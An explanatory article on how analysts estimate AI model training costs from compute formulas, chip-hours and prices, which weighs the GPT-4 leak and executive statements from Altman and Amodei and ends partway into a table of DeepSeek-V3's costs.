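# Estimating AI training costs when developers withhold compute, hardware and spending figures

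## What is a training cost, and which figures do developers withhold?

The training cost of an artificial intelligence model is the money its developer spends to produce it, mostly on computer chips and research staff. Few leading developers publish this figure, and several no longer publish the technical details that outsiders could use to calculate it, so analysts estimate it from the available evidence. Their estimates help show who can afford to build the most capable models and how fast costs are growing. The estimates are easy to misread because a careful analyst can put the cost of the same model at either $40 million or $800 million, depending on what the figure includes.

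Most of the models in question are large language models, programs that learn to predict text. Each contains billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training software feeds the model text in short pieces called tokens, compares its prediction of each next token with the real one, and adjusts the parameters to improve later predictions. The total number of arithmetic operations this takes is the *training compute*, measured in floating point operations (FLOP). FLOP is easily confused with FLOP per second (FLOP/s), which measures a chip's speed.

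Developers run many experiments, and abandon some attempts, before the *final training run*, the one that produces the model they release. Estimates of training compute usually cover only that run.

### Two routes to training compute

An analyst who knows the size of the model and the amount of text can count the operations directly:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

*Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, derives the six by counting operations. Making a prediction from one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

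The formula is easy to apply to GPT-3, which OpenAI presented in 2020, because *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reports the language model's 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. The result is 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. The token count includes repeated passes over the same text, such as the roughly 3.4 passes GPT-3 made through its copy of Wikipedia.

Some models route each token to only a few of many internal "experts". For these models, the formula needs the *active parameters*, the ones used for each token, because using the total can make the estimate far too high. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) lists a Google translation model, GShard-600B, with 619 billion parameters, of which 0.25 percent are active on any token. GShard-600B has more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3,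 but its training took 1.33 × 10²² FLOP, less than a twentieth of GPT-3's total.

The other route starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed per chip × utilization

Multiplying the first two terms gives *chip-hours*, where one chip-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. *Utilization* is the share of a chip's theoretical peak speed that the run achieves. It falls well short of 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and other chips. Epoch AI puts typical utilization for large runs at 30 to 50 percent.

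Epoch AI's worked example is ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI's blog post put the training of its large version at roughly 2,500 V100-days, the V100 being a chip made by Nvidia. The chip's documentation supplies the peak speed, 125 trillion FLOP/s when it calculates with 16-bit numbers. With utilization at 30 percent, the sum is:

2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds per day × 125 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.30 = 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP

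Of these values, OpenAI disclosed only the chip-days and the type of chip. Epoch AI inferred the 16-bit format from the date and the size of the company, and assumed the 30 percent utilization. At 50 percent, the answer rises to 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. The number format can matter more. For MedBERT, a medical model that took one V100 a week to train, Epoch AI estimates that unreported details of the arithmetic could change the compute estimate by a factor of four. This is why Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information.

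GPT-3's training compute can be estimated from either its hardware and running time or its parameter count. Patterson and colleagues list 10,000 V100s running for 14.8 days at a measured 24.6 trillion FLOP/s each, about 20 percent of peak. Multiplying these figures gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the result of the parameter formula. This match is weaker evidence than it looks because the 14.8 days may not have been measured independently. OpenAI supplied both the total compute and the measured speed, and the running time may have been calculated by dividing the total compute by the speed per chip and the number of chips.

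### From compute to dollars

The step to money is one multiplication:

cost of the run = chip-hours × price per chip-hour

ImageGPT's training run used 2,500 chip-days, or 60,000 chip-hours. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost $120,000. This estimate doesn't require the compute figure.

More often the analyst has an estimate of compute but no chip-hours, and must calculate them by dividing the compute by the chip's peak speed, the utilization and the 3,600 seconds in an hour. In this calculation, overestimating utilization makes the result too low instead of too high. GPT-3 took about 3.55 million V100-hours at its measured utilization of 20 percent. An analyst who knew only the compute and the chip, and assumed 30 percent, would get 2.3 million and underestimate the cost by about a third.

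There are two ways to price a chip-hour, and Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) use both in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. *Amortized cost* is based on the value the hardware loses during the chip-hours a training run uses. Chips lose value as better ones appear, and the paper assumes that a chip keeps about 72 percent of its value after a year. At that rate, 90 days of training on a chip worth $10,000 at the start costs about $800, plus electricity. *Cloud-price cost* is the number of chip-hours multiplied by the hourly rate a cloud company charges to rent the same chips. On average, it was about twice the amortized cost.

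### Why a cost needs a stated scope

Cottier and colleagues also show that an estimate of training cost can vary widely depending on which costs it includes. Their estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, differ mainly for this reason. The estimates also rely on secondhand reports about the model's hardware, and Epoch AI places the underlying compute figure in its least certain category.

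| What the figure counts | Estimate for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Hardware value used up in the final training run, plus energy | about $40 million |
| Hardware value used up over the whole development of the model | about $90 million |
| Purchase of the hardware in the training cluster | about $800 million |

The increase from $40 million to $90 million covers experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model for use. Outsiders rarely see any of this. Cottier and colleagues account for it by multiplying the compute of the final run by a factor that they think has a 90 percent chance of lying between 1.2 and 4. They based the factor on what is known about three language models, GPT-3, OPT-175B and BLOOM, and about how Meta uses its AI machines. Patterson and colleagues report another case, in which an automated search for model designs used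 about as much compute as the final training. The evidence is limited, and the top of the range is more than three times the bottom.

Even $90 million is less than the full *development cost*, which also includes research staff. Cottier and colleagues estimated this full cost for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra. Hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of the total, and staff costs, including equity, made up 29 to 49 percent. At those hardware percentages, GPT-4's $90 million of hardware implies a total of roughly $140 million to $190 million.

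The $800 million is the capital a company would need to buy such a cluster outright. The chips keep most of their value after the run and are then used for other work, so this sum doesn't measure what training GPT-4 used up. Cottier and colleagues generally found purchase costs to be about 10 to 100 times amortized costs. Their method leaves out the data center around the cluster and the cost of acquiring training data.

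Data can be a large part of the cost of training. IBM is one of the few companies to publish a breakdown, which *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) quotes. IBM estimated that Granite 3 8B, a small language model, cost $10 million in total. Data processing took $4 million of that. The final pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk text, took $2 million, the search for good training settings took another $2 million, and post-training and its experiments took the last $2 million. Granite's cost could therefore be truthfully reported as $2 million or $10 million, depending on whether the figure covers only the final run or everything. The software company Writer also publishes its costs but divides them quite differently. Of a total of $7 million to $8 million, it spent about $6 million on compute and around $1.5 million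 on research and development. The two breakdowns differ too much to suggest a standard ratio between the cost of the final run and the rest.

### What developers stopped publishing

In 2020 OpenAI published most of what an analyst needs to estimate GPT-3's training cost. Brown and colleagues reported the model's parameter count, training tokens, layer dimensions and data mixture, as well as the chip type and the cluster's supplier (Microsoft). They also included a chart of training compute and an appendix explaining how they calculated it.

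Three years later OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. Analysts therefore can't calculate the compute from either parameters and tokens or chips and hours. The report's charts do plot GPT-4 alongside the much smaller models from which OpenAI predicted its performance, some of which used 10,000 times less compute. But the charts give each model's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's, so readers can't tell how much compute any of the models used.

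In the report, OpenAI gave two reasons, the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models, and said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to weigh these concerns against transparency. Kahn (2023), in the *Fortune* article *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says...*, reports that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, said the secrecy was primarily a response to competition, because OpenAI did not want rivals to copy the model quickly. He said safety would become an important reason as models became more capable. Competition also explains more of what developers have withheld since, because a chip count helps a rival work out how much a model cost to train but is of little use to someone seeking to misuse it.

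Other developers also disclose less than they used to. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and Princeton, scores AI companies on 100 yes-or-no disclosure items. Wan and colleagues report that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall reflects a harder test, since 55 of the 100 items were new and only nine stayed exactly the same. The companies scored also changed, and only seven agreed to submit reports, down from 14. But some of the decline reflects companies withholding figures they once shared. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed a training compute of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure for the 2025 edition.

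Nine of the 100 items concern compute, and the 13 companies averaged 26 percent on them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero. Google, Amazon, Alibaba and xAI each earned one point, for naming who provides their computers. DeepSeek earned four, including points for disclosing the hardware and duration of its final run, which are enough to calculate chip-hours. Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute of the final run, the compute including research, or the cost in dollars.

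Both operate at a small scale, which limits how much others can learn from their figures. Wan and colleagues point out that the developers of the models that appear to use the most compute, according to Epoch AI's estimates, disclose the least. Confirmed costs therefore come mostly from small models, while people want estimates for the largest ones.

The gaps have begun to distort statistics about the field as well. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from the university's institute for human-centered AI, found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not disclosed parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for several of their most resource-intensive recent models. Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but Stanford HAI warns that this probably understates real growth because the largest models are no longer in the data. Its charts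 still show training compute rising steeply, but the points for recent American models are outside estimates, so Stanford HAI cautions that nobody can fully substantiate the comparison between American and Chinese models.

### Figures that regulators can see

Governments can sometimes obtain figures that developers withhold from the public. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to keep technical documentation on each model. *Annex XI* (2024) requires this documentation to include the compute used in training, for instance as a number of floating point operations, along with the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption. An official who had the compute and time figures and also knew the type of chip could use the steps above to estimate the cost in dollars.

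According to Mondaq's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data*, developers maintain technical documentation and share information with regulators and with companies that build on the model, but they are only required to publish a summary of the training data. That summary describes the kinds and sources of content, which helps little in estimating cost.

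According to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance guide, developers must also notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of reaching 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute, or of reasonably foreseeing that they will. That threshold is about 32 times the compute used to train GPT-3. The documentation rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models released before then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

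## How is a cost worked out from leaked technical details?

When a developer publishes none of the numbers needed to calculate compute and cost, analysts sometimes use leaked ones. The main example is GPT-4. On 10 July 2023, about four months after OpenAI released the model, the subscription chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), which described the model's size, training data and training hardware. Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered the information "from many sources" but named none.

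The figures were behind a paywall, but the next day ykk648 (2023), a user of the code-sharing site GitHub, posted a copy of the text under the same title. The details also spread on Twitter and Pastebin, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023).

### What the leak contained

In the copy that ykk648 posted, Patel and Wong describe GPT-4 as a "mixture of experts", the usual name for a model that routes tokens among internal experts. They report 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, and about 55 billion further parameters that every token uses. Two experts handle each token. The model's size follows by addition:

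total parameters = 16 × 111 billion + 55 billion ≈ 1.83 trillion

active parameters = 2 × 111 billion + 55 billion = 277 billion

Patel and Wong round these to 1.8 trillion and 280 billion. They put the training data at about 13 trillion tokens, counting repeats, since the model went through its text twice and its code four times. They put the training compute at 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 68 times GPT-3's. The run used about 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips for 90 to 100 days at 32 to 36 percent utilization. They wrote that at $1 per chip-hour, it would have cost about $63 million.

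That sum covers only the final training run. Patel and Wong warn that it leaves out experiments, failed runs, data gathering, staff and later training based on human ratings of the model's answers. It probably also leaves out a later stage that taught the model to handle images, which used about 2 trillion more tokens according to The Decoder's summary of the leak. If that stage used the same number of active parameters, it would add about 15 percent to the compute.

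Patel and Wong also estimated that about 8,192 of Nvidia's newer H100 chips could repeat the run in about 55 days, at a cost of $21.5 million at $2 per chip-hour. This is a hypothetical price for mid-2023, and OpenAI never paid it.

Patel and Wong were more confident about some details than others. They wrote "we believe" about the total parameter count, "allegedly" about how the model picks its experts, and "we hear" about one detail of how OpenAI divided the model among its chips. They admitted they had found out little about the human ratings. But they stated the token count, the chips and the running time without qualification, and these figures matter most for cost. A reader can't tell whether a source supplied them or Patel and Wong worked them out.

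### Checking the figures against each other

The hardware figures give the chip-hours directly:

25,000 chips × 90 to 100 days × 24 hours = 54 to 60 million chip-hours

At $1 per chip-hour, the run would cost $54 million to $60 million, less than the published $63 million. To reach $63 million, 25,000 chips would have to run for 105 days. Rounding may explain the difference, since the chip count is approximate.

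Even an analyst who fully trusts the leaked hardware figures has to choose a price, and that choice matters much more than this discrepancy. Patel and Wong's $1 per chip-hour was hypothetical, and at $2 the same chip-hours would cost twice as much, $108 million to $120 million. Cottier and colleagues' estimate of $40 million for the final run is lower because it uses an amortized cost instead of a rental price.

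The same chip-hours also give an estimate of compute. The A100's peak speed is 312 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the low and high ends of the leaked ranges work out as follows:

54 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.32 = 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP

60 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 312 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.36 = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The published 2.15 × 10²⁵ falls in the middle. The parameter formula comes closer still:

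6 × 277 billion active parameters × 13 trillion tokens = 2.16 × 10²⁵ FLOP

A check like this can expose an impossible set of figures. If someone had reported the same tokens and hardware but claimed that GPT-4 used all 1.8 trillion parameters for every token, training would have taken 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At least one of those figures would have to be wrong, because 25,000 A100s running at peak speed for 100 days can perform only 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

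### Why agreement is weak evidence

The two routes agree well, but as with GPT-3, they may not be independent. Anyone who has the compute, the chips and the running time can calculate the utilization by rearranging the hardware formula. With the rounded 280 billion active parameters, the compute is 2.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Dividing this by what 25,000 A100s could do at peak speed gives 36.0 percent for a 90-day run and 32.4 percent for a 100-day run, which are the two ends of the published range. An engineer who had measured the utilization would more likely have passed on a single number, or a range unrelated to the run length, so Patel and Wong probably calculated it themselves. If they did, the hardware route just returns the compute figure that went into it and is bound to agree with the parameter route.

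The leak's figure of 30 gigabytes of model parameters per chip has the same weakness. It fits the leak's other numbers, but it is calculated from them, so it adds no new evidence about the model's size. Patel and Wong had heard that OpenAI split each copy of the model 8 ways in one respect and 15 ways in another, or across 120 chips in all. At two bytes per parameter, a model of 1.8 trillion parameters then takes up 30 gigabytes on each chip. Patel and Wong remark that this would make sense if many of OpenAI's A100s had 40 gigabytes of memory.

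The consistency is still some evidence for the figures. If Patel and Wong got the hardware figures from one person and the model's design from another, the implied utilization could have come out at 5 percent or 90 percent. SemiAnalysis' *The AI Brick Wall*, from January 2023, put the upper limit for training language models on A100s at about 60 percent, so a result of 32 to 36 percent is believable. Carelessly invented figures could have failed this test, but figures invented by someone who knows the industry, or misremembered by an honest source, could pass it. Any chip count that implies a utilization between about 30 and 50 percent looks normal, so the count could be wrong by a large margin without appearing so.

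### The chip count changed a year later

SemiAnalysis later gave a different chip count. In June 2024, *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball 2024) repeated the training compute of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the duration of 90 to 100 days, but put the hardware at about 20,000 A100s with a combined peak speed of 6.28 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. At that speed the cluster could perform 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days or 5.4 × 10²⁵ in 100, so the implied utilization rises to between 40 and 44 percent.

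They did not explain the change, and it weakens part of the original account. In 2023 Patel and Wong called the utilization "extremely low" and blamed frequent restarts after failures and slow connections between parts of the cluster. Using 20,000 chips implies higher utilization, which leaves much less to explain. Patel and Nishball say leading developers achieve 40 percent when they train trillion-parameter models with 16-bit numbers on newer H100s.

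The chip count fell by a fifth while the compute stayed the same. If SemiAnalysis had calculated the compute from the hardware, the compute should have fallen too, unless utilization happened to rise just enough to offset the drop. More likely, SemiAnalysis got the compute figure of 2.15 × 10²⁵ from the parameters and tokens, or directly from a source, and then worked out the utilization needed to match it to the hardware.

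Twenty thousand chips running for 90 to 100 days use 43 million to 48 million chip-hours. At $1 per chip-hour, that costs $43 million to $48 million, roughly a quarter to a third less than the $63 million that people still quote.

### Looking for independent confirmation

Epoch AI lists GPT-4's training compute as 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, almost the same as the leaked figure. It says it estimated this from the training hardware and duration. OpenAI has published neither, so Epoch AI had to rely on secondhand reports such as the leak, and its figure can't count as independent confirmation.

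In June 2023, before the SemiAnalysis article, George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai, gave a supporting account. He said that GPT-4 consisted of eight models of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in total. The Decoder found no statement from OpenAI but quoted Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. Chintala wrote "i might have heard the same" and guessed that people were sharing such information but did not want to say it publicly.

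At least three parties had heard of a total near 1.8 trillion parameters, which makes the figure more credible, though they may all have heard it from the same few people. Hotz also described a different design, with eight large experts instead of 16 smaller ones. That difference changes the compute, so his account could imply quite a different cost even though the total size is similar. If two of his eight experts handled each token, GPT-4 would have at least 440 billion active parameters. Training it on 13 trillion tokens would then take 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 60 percent more than SemiAnalysis reported.

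In August 2023, a month after the leak, Hotz, writing as geohot (2023), stated in *A Really Big Computer* that training GPT-4 took about 90 days on 25,000 A100s, and put the compute at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The chip count and duration were already online by then, and he gave no source for them, so they add little evidence.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was better placed to know because his company made the chips. According to Chiang's transcript of his speech at Nvidia's annual conference in March 2024, Huang said that OpenAI's latest state-of-the-art model had about 1.8 trillion parameters and needed several trillion tokens of training data. AIwire's *The Generative AI Future Is Now, Nvidia's Huang Says* (2024) identified the model as GPT-4. Later in the speech, Huang said that training a GPT model of that size "apparently" took three to five months on 25,000 Ampere-generation chips,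 which include the A100.

This is the strongest outside support for the leak, but it is not very strong. Huang spoke eight months after the SemiAnalysis article, and his "apparently" suggests that he was repeating something he had heard or read. His compute figure also differs from the leaked one. ZDNET's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang unveils next-gen 'Blackwell' chip family at GTC* quotes him as saying that such a model needs 30 billion quadrillion operations, which is 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In Chiang's transcript, he more loosely says 30, 40 or 50 billion quadrillion and calls what follows "CEO math".

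Huang added that about 8,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips (the H100 and its relatives) could do the same job in 90 days. Patel and Wong had estimated that a similar number of H100s would need only 55 days, so Nvidia apparently did its own calculation instead of copying theirs. But any calculation of how fast newer chips could train GPT-4 has to assume GPT-4's size, so it can't confirm that size.

The accounts differ as follows. The last column assumes the A100's 16-bit peak speed.

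| Account | A100-generation chips | Running time | Training compute (FLOP) | Implied utilization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Wong, July 2023 | 25,000 | 90–100 days | 2.15 × 10²⁵ | 32–35% |
| geohot, August 2023 | 25,000 | about 90 days | 3 × 10²⁵ | 49% |
| Huang, transcribed by Chiang, March 2024 | 25,000 | 3–5 months | 3–5 × 10²⁵ | 30–82% |
| Patel and Nishball, June 2024 | 20,000 | 90–100 days | 2.15 × 10²⁵ | 40–44% |

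The 82 percent comes from combining Huang's highest compute with his shortest running time. It is well above the 60 percent limit, so those two figures can't both be right. Nothing else in the table is impossible. The run could have taken anywhere from 43 million chip-hours (20,000 chips for 90 days) to 90 million (25,000 chips for five months). At $1 per chip-hour, that is $43 million to $90 million.

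A statement by Inflection, a rival developer, provides a different kind of check on the leaked figure. The company wrote that its Inflection-2.5 model used "40% of the compute of GPT-4", and it had reported 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for an earlier model, Inflection-2. Epoch AI assumes that the newer and better model took at least as much, which would mean GPT-4 took at least 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is only about a sixth more than the leaked figure. However, Inflection had no obvious access to OpenAI's records and may have taken GPT-4's compute from the leak.

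OpenAI has added little beyond chief executive Sam Altman's remark that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which confirms none of the technical figures. A cloud invoice or court exhibit stating the chip-hours would be far better evidence than anything above. Without one, the leaked compute is a reasonable central estimate, but Huang's figures and Hotz's design suggest it could easily be too low by half. The total of 1.8 trillion parameters has the most support, but the cost depends on the active parameters, and SemiAnalysis is the only detailed source for those.

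### When the leak is already a dollar figure

Some leaks concern money rather than technical details. *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* (Seetharaman, 2024), published in the *Wall Street Journal* in December 2024, describes the project code-named Orion, which OpenAI intended to become GPT-5. The article's opening, which the news digest OODA Loop reprinted under the same title, cites people close to the project and reports at least two large training runs that fell short of what researchers had hoped for.

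Seetharaman put the computing bill for a six-month run at "around half a billion dollars", based on public and private estimates of various aspects of the training. This is an estimate of what a run of that length can cost, and the passage doesn't give the length of either Orion run. It would therefore be a mistake to double the figure and report that OpenAI spent $1 billion on two failed runs.

To estimate how much compute $500 million could buy, an analyst has to work backwards and make a new assumption at every step. At the $2 per H100-hour that Patel and Wong used, the money pays for 250 million chip-hours, or about 57,000 chips running for six months. At 40 percent utilization with 16-bit numbers, those chips would perform about 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 17 times the leaked figure for GPT-4. At $4 per chip-hour, the compute would be half as much. Seetharaman's sources may have used different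 chips and prices. Outsiders could check the chip count in the GPT-4 leak against the compute, but here they have only one rounded number and no second figure to check it against.

### How to judge a leak

What each source supplied matters more than the number of sources. Patel and Wong had "many sources" for an article with dozens of details, but the chip count could have come from only one of them. The *Journal* article has a similar problem. Several people close to the project described the disappointing results, which makes the cost estimate in the same paragraph look better sourced than it is.

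A leak is most reliable on the matters its source handled directly. An engineer who ran the cluster would know how many chips the run used and for how many days, but perhaps not the price. A finance employee could know the bill without knowing how much of it was for one run. Nvidia can count the chips it sells, but it can't directly see how many parameters a customer's model uses for each token. With most leaks, however, readers aren't told who supplied which figure.

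Dates help in judging how reliable a leak is. Someone who describes a finished run can report what happened, whereas a leak from the middle of a project may describe plans, or runs that the developer later abandons. The *Journal* published its account of Orion while OpenAI was still developing the model. Dates also show whether one source could have copied another. Hotz's parameter count carries some weight because he gave it before the SemiAnalysis article appeared, but his chip count carries almost none because he gave it afterwards.

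Most people who pass on such figures have something to gain. SemiAnalysis sells subscriptions, and detailed secrets attract subscribers, though badly wrong numbers would also hurt a newsletter that investors and engineers read. Patel and Wong were also arguing that other companies could replicate GPT-4, and a moderate cost supports that argument. Huang was introducing Blackwell, the chip generation after Hopper, when he said that 2,000 Blackwell chips could do what had taken 25,000 older ones. A larger old cluster makes the new product look better. These incentives suggest which way an error would probably go, but they don't show that any figure is false.

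Specific figures are easier to prove wrong. Because SemiAnalysis published a chip count, a duration and a compute figure, readers can see that the $63 million is slightly too high for the stated hardware, and that the later chip count implies a different utilization. A vague figure like "around half a billion dollars" would be consistent with almost any later discovery. Detail also makes a leak seem authoritative, but it doesn't prove the leak is genuine, because a forger can supply as much of it as an insider.

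The most common mistake is to treat repetition as confirmation. When The Decoder updated its story on Hotz's claims, it described the SemiAnalysis article as "confirming" most of them, although Hotz and SemiAnalysis disagree about the model's experts. *GPT-4’s details are leaked*, a social media thread that copied the figures, labels the mixture-of-experts design "Confirmed" and adds the poster's theory about a hand-collected set of college textbooks. Inspire2Rise, a technology blog, reported that OpenAI had paid $21.5 million for its run on A100s, but that figure was the cost of a hypothetical repeat on H100s.

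Careful organizations do this too, in a milder way. Writing for Epoch AI, Lee (2025) refers in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* to "the 90 to 100 days it took to train the original GPT-4" without saying that the number came from a leak. The *Journal*'s estimate came to be repeated as fact much faster. An AI-generated abstract of Seetharaman's article says each run cost about half a billion dollars, and the technology site Notebookcheck gives $500 million "per attempt". Before using such a figure, an analyst should trace it to where it first appeared and count all articles that lead to the same newsletter as one source.

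## What does an executive's statement about cost establish?

Executives can see their own company's bills and speak under their own names, so their remarks about cost avoid two weaknesses of leaks. But the remarks are usually short, and few make clear which costs they cover.

The best-known executive statement about training cost concerns GPT-4. On 13 April 2023, a month after OpenAI released the model, Sam Altman spoke over Zoom at an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) (BigDATAwire, 2023). According to Kundu, in *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, someone asked Altman about speculation that training GPT-4 had cost $100 million, and he said it had cost more but did not elaborate.

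The $100 million figure therefore came from other people's speculation, and Altman added only that it was too low. His answer gives a lower bound but no upper bound, so it is consistent with both $110 million and $800 million. He also didn't specify whether he meant the final training run or the whole development of the model. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) reports that he told the same audience OpenAI had waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, so he was describing money the company had already spent.

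### Which costs did Altman mean?

Altman may have meant the final run alone. Cottier and colleagues put the amortized cost of that run at $40 million, and it might have cost about $80 million at cloud prices. Both figures are below Altman's floor, but neither is precise enough to rule this reading out. For amortized costs on chips like GPT-4's, Cottier and colleagues give a 90% interval (a range they believe has a 90% chance of containing the true value) of 0.3 to 4 times the estimate, which is $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4.

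The leaked hardware figures lead to a similar result. At 43 million to 60 million chip-hours, the final run would have cost more than $100 million only if OpenAI paid at least $1.70 to $2.30 per chip-hour, about twice the $1 that SemiAnalysis assumed.

If Altman meant the whole development, which is the more likely reading, his statement is consistent with the estimate of roughly $140 million to $190 million without assuming a high price, since that range is well above his $100 million floor. His statement doesn't confirm the estimate, though, because it is consistent with any total above $100 million.

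A year later Altman declined to discuss the numbers. Stanford eCorner's *The Possibilities of AI* (2024) transcribes a talk at Stanford in which the host, Ravi Belani, said he had heard that GPT-3 cost $100 million and GPT-4 cost $400 million, and invited Altman to correct him. Altman did not, and agreed only that costs would keep growing. His silence is not evidence for either figure, because he left the GPT-3 figure uncorrected even though it is almost certainly far too high. Cottier and colleagues put the hardware cost of GPT-3's entire development at $4 million, and *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear* (Meyer, 2024) reports that the cloud company Lambda suggested a training cost of over $4.6 million.

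### Separating past spending from forecasts

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has talked about training costs more often than most of his peers, and he often moves from present costs to future ones within a few sentences. In April 2024 he told the journalist Ezra Klein that current models cost about $100 million to train, "plus or minus factor two or three". He added that models then in training were "closer in cost to $1 billion", and that he expected $5 billion or $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO believes leading AI models will soon cost up to ten* quotes the answer in full.

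Only the first of these figures describes finished models, and it covers the industry instead of any one model. The second describes work in progress, whose cost could still change, and the third is a forecast. The second figure is also vaguer than it sounds, since a model costing $600 million is closer to $1 billion than to $100 million.

Cottier and colleagues took the second figure to mean that a developer would spend close to a billion dollars on a single run in 2024, and they assumed this was an amortized cost. Amodei had mentioned neither a single run nor amortization. Their own trend starts from GPT-4's $40 million, grows 2.4 times a year and reaches $1 billion only around the start of 2027, about two years later than Amodei suggested. Part of this gap could exist because Amodei's figures include more costs. His $100 million for models of the day is two and a half times the $40 million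 that Cottier and colleagues give for the most expensive one. If the extra costs explain that difference, his $1 billion corresponds to $400 million on their scale. Their trend reaches that level in late 2025, which would halve the gap.

Amodei's forecasts also changed quickly. In July 2024, Shibu (2024) reported similar figures for current models and those in training, from Amodei's appearance on a podcast with the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund. According to ITPro's *$100 billion to build an AI model*, Amodei predicted on the same podcast that costs would reach $10 billion and then $100 billion over "2025, 2026, maybe 2027". In a later interview with Lex Fridman, summarized by the Marketing AI Institute, he guessed that runs cost about $1 billion at the time, and would cost a few billion the next year and perhaps more than $10 billion in 2026. The $100 billion now referred to the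 training clusters that companies would hope to build by 2027, which is a different quantity from the cost of a run. A $100 billion cluster might correspond to a run costing $1 billion to $10 billion, at Cottier and colleagues' ratios of purchase cost to amortized cost.

Amodei's most useful statement is about Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's own models. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a January 2025 response to the excitement over the Chinese developer DeepSeek, he wrote that Sonnet was a mid-sized model that had cost "a few $10M's to train". He declined to give an exact number, but he named the model, described a finished run, and said the training had not involved any larger or more expensive model, which rules out one hidden expense. He probably meant something close to the cost of the final run, because he was comparing Sonnet with DeepSeek's figure for training a single model,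 which he distinguished from the overall cost of research and development.

Amodei's argument in the essay also implies a rough ceiling. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and he judged DeepSeek's model to be worse than the leading American ones by a factor of about two. By this reasoning, it would be normal for DeepSeek's model to cost about an eighth as much as American models from a year earlier. He then wrote that DeepSeek was "on-trend at best". If that applies to Sonnet, then Sonnet cost at most about eight times DeepSeek's $6 million, or $48 million, to train. Both factors are guesses, but the ceiling holds as long as Amodei applied them consistently to a cost he knew.

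Amodei said Sonnet was trained 9 to 12 months before the essay, or roughly January to April 2024. So Anthropic was training a model for tens of millions of dollars at about the time he told Klein that models in training cost closer to $1 billion. He may have had larger models or other companies in mind, so the two statements don't conflict. But an analyst who had applied the $1 billion figure to Sonnet would have overestimated its cost at least tenfold.

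Some of Amodei's figures are only examples. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes him explaining AI economics to John Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe. Amodei began with "Let's say" a company trains a $100 million model in 2023, and the model earns $200 million the next year while the company trains one that costs $1 billion. The round numbers keep the arithmetic simple. They resemble his other estimates, but he wasn't disclosing what Anthropic spent.

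Other statements from 2025 and 2026 concern whole companies. In August 2025 Altman said that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centers (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*). This was planned spending, and the data centers would serve users as well as train many models over several years. Amodei warned that a company could go bankrupt if its growth forecast were off by a year (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). His warning helps explain how companies decide how much computing capacity to buy, but no one can calculate a model's cost from it.

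### DeepSeek's $5.576 million

Some companies publish a precise figure for a narrow set of costs. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip-hours for each stage of training a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active. DeepSeek used H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 that American export rules allowed in China until October 2023.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
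|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
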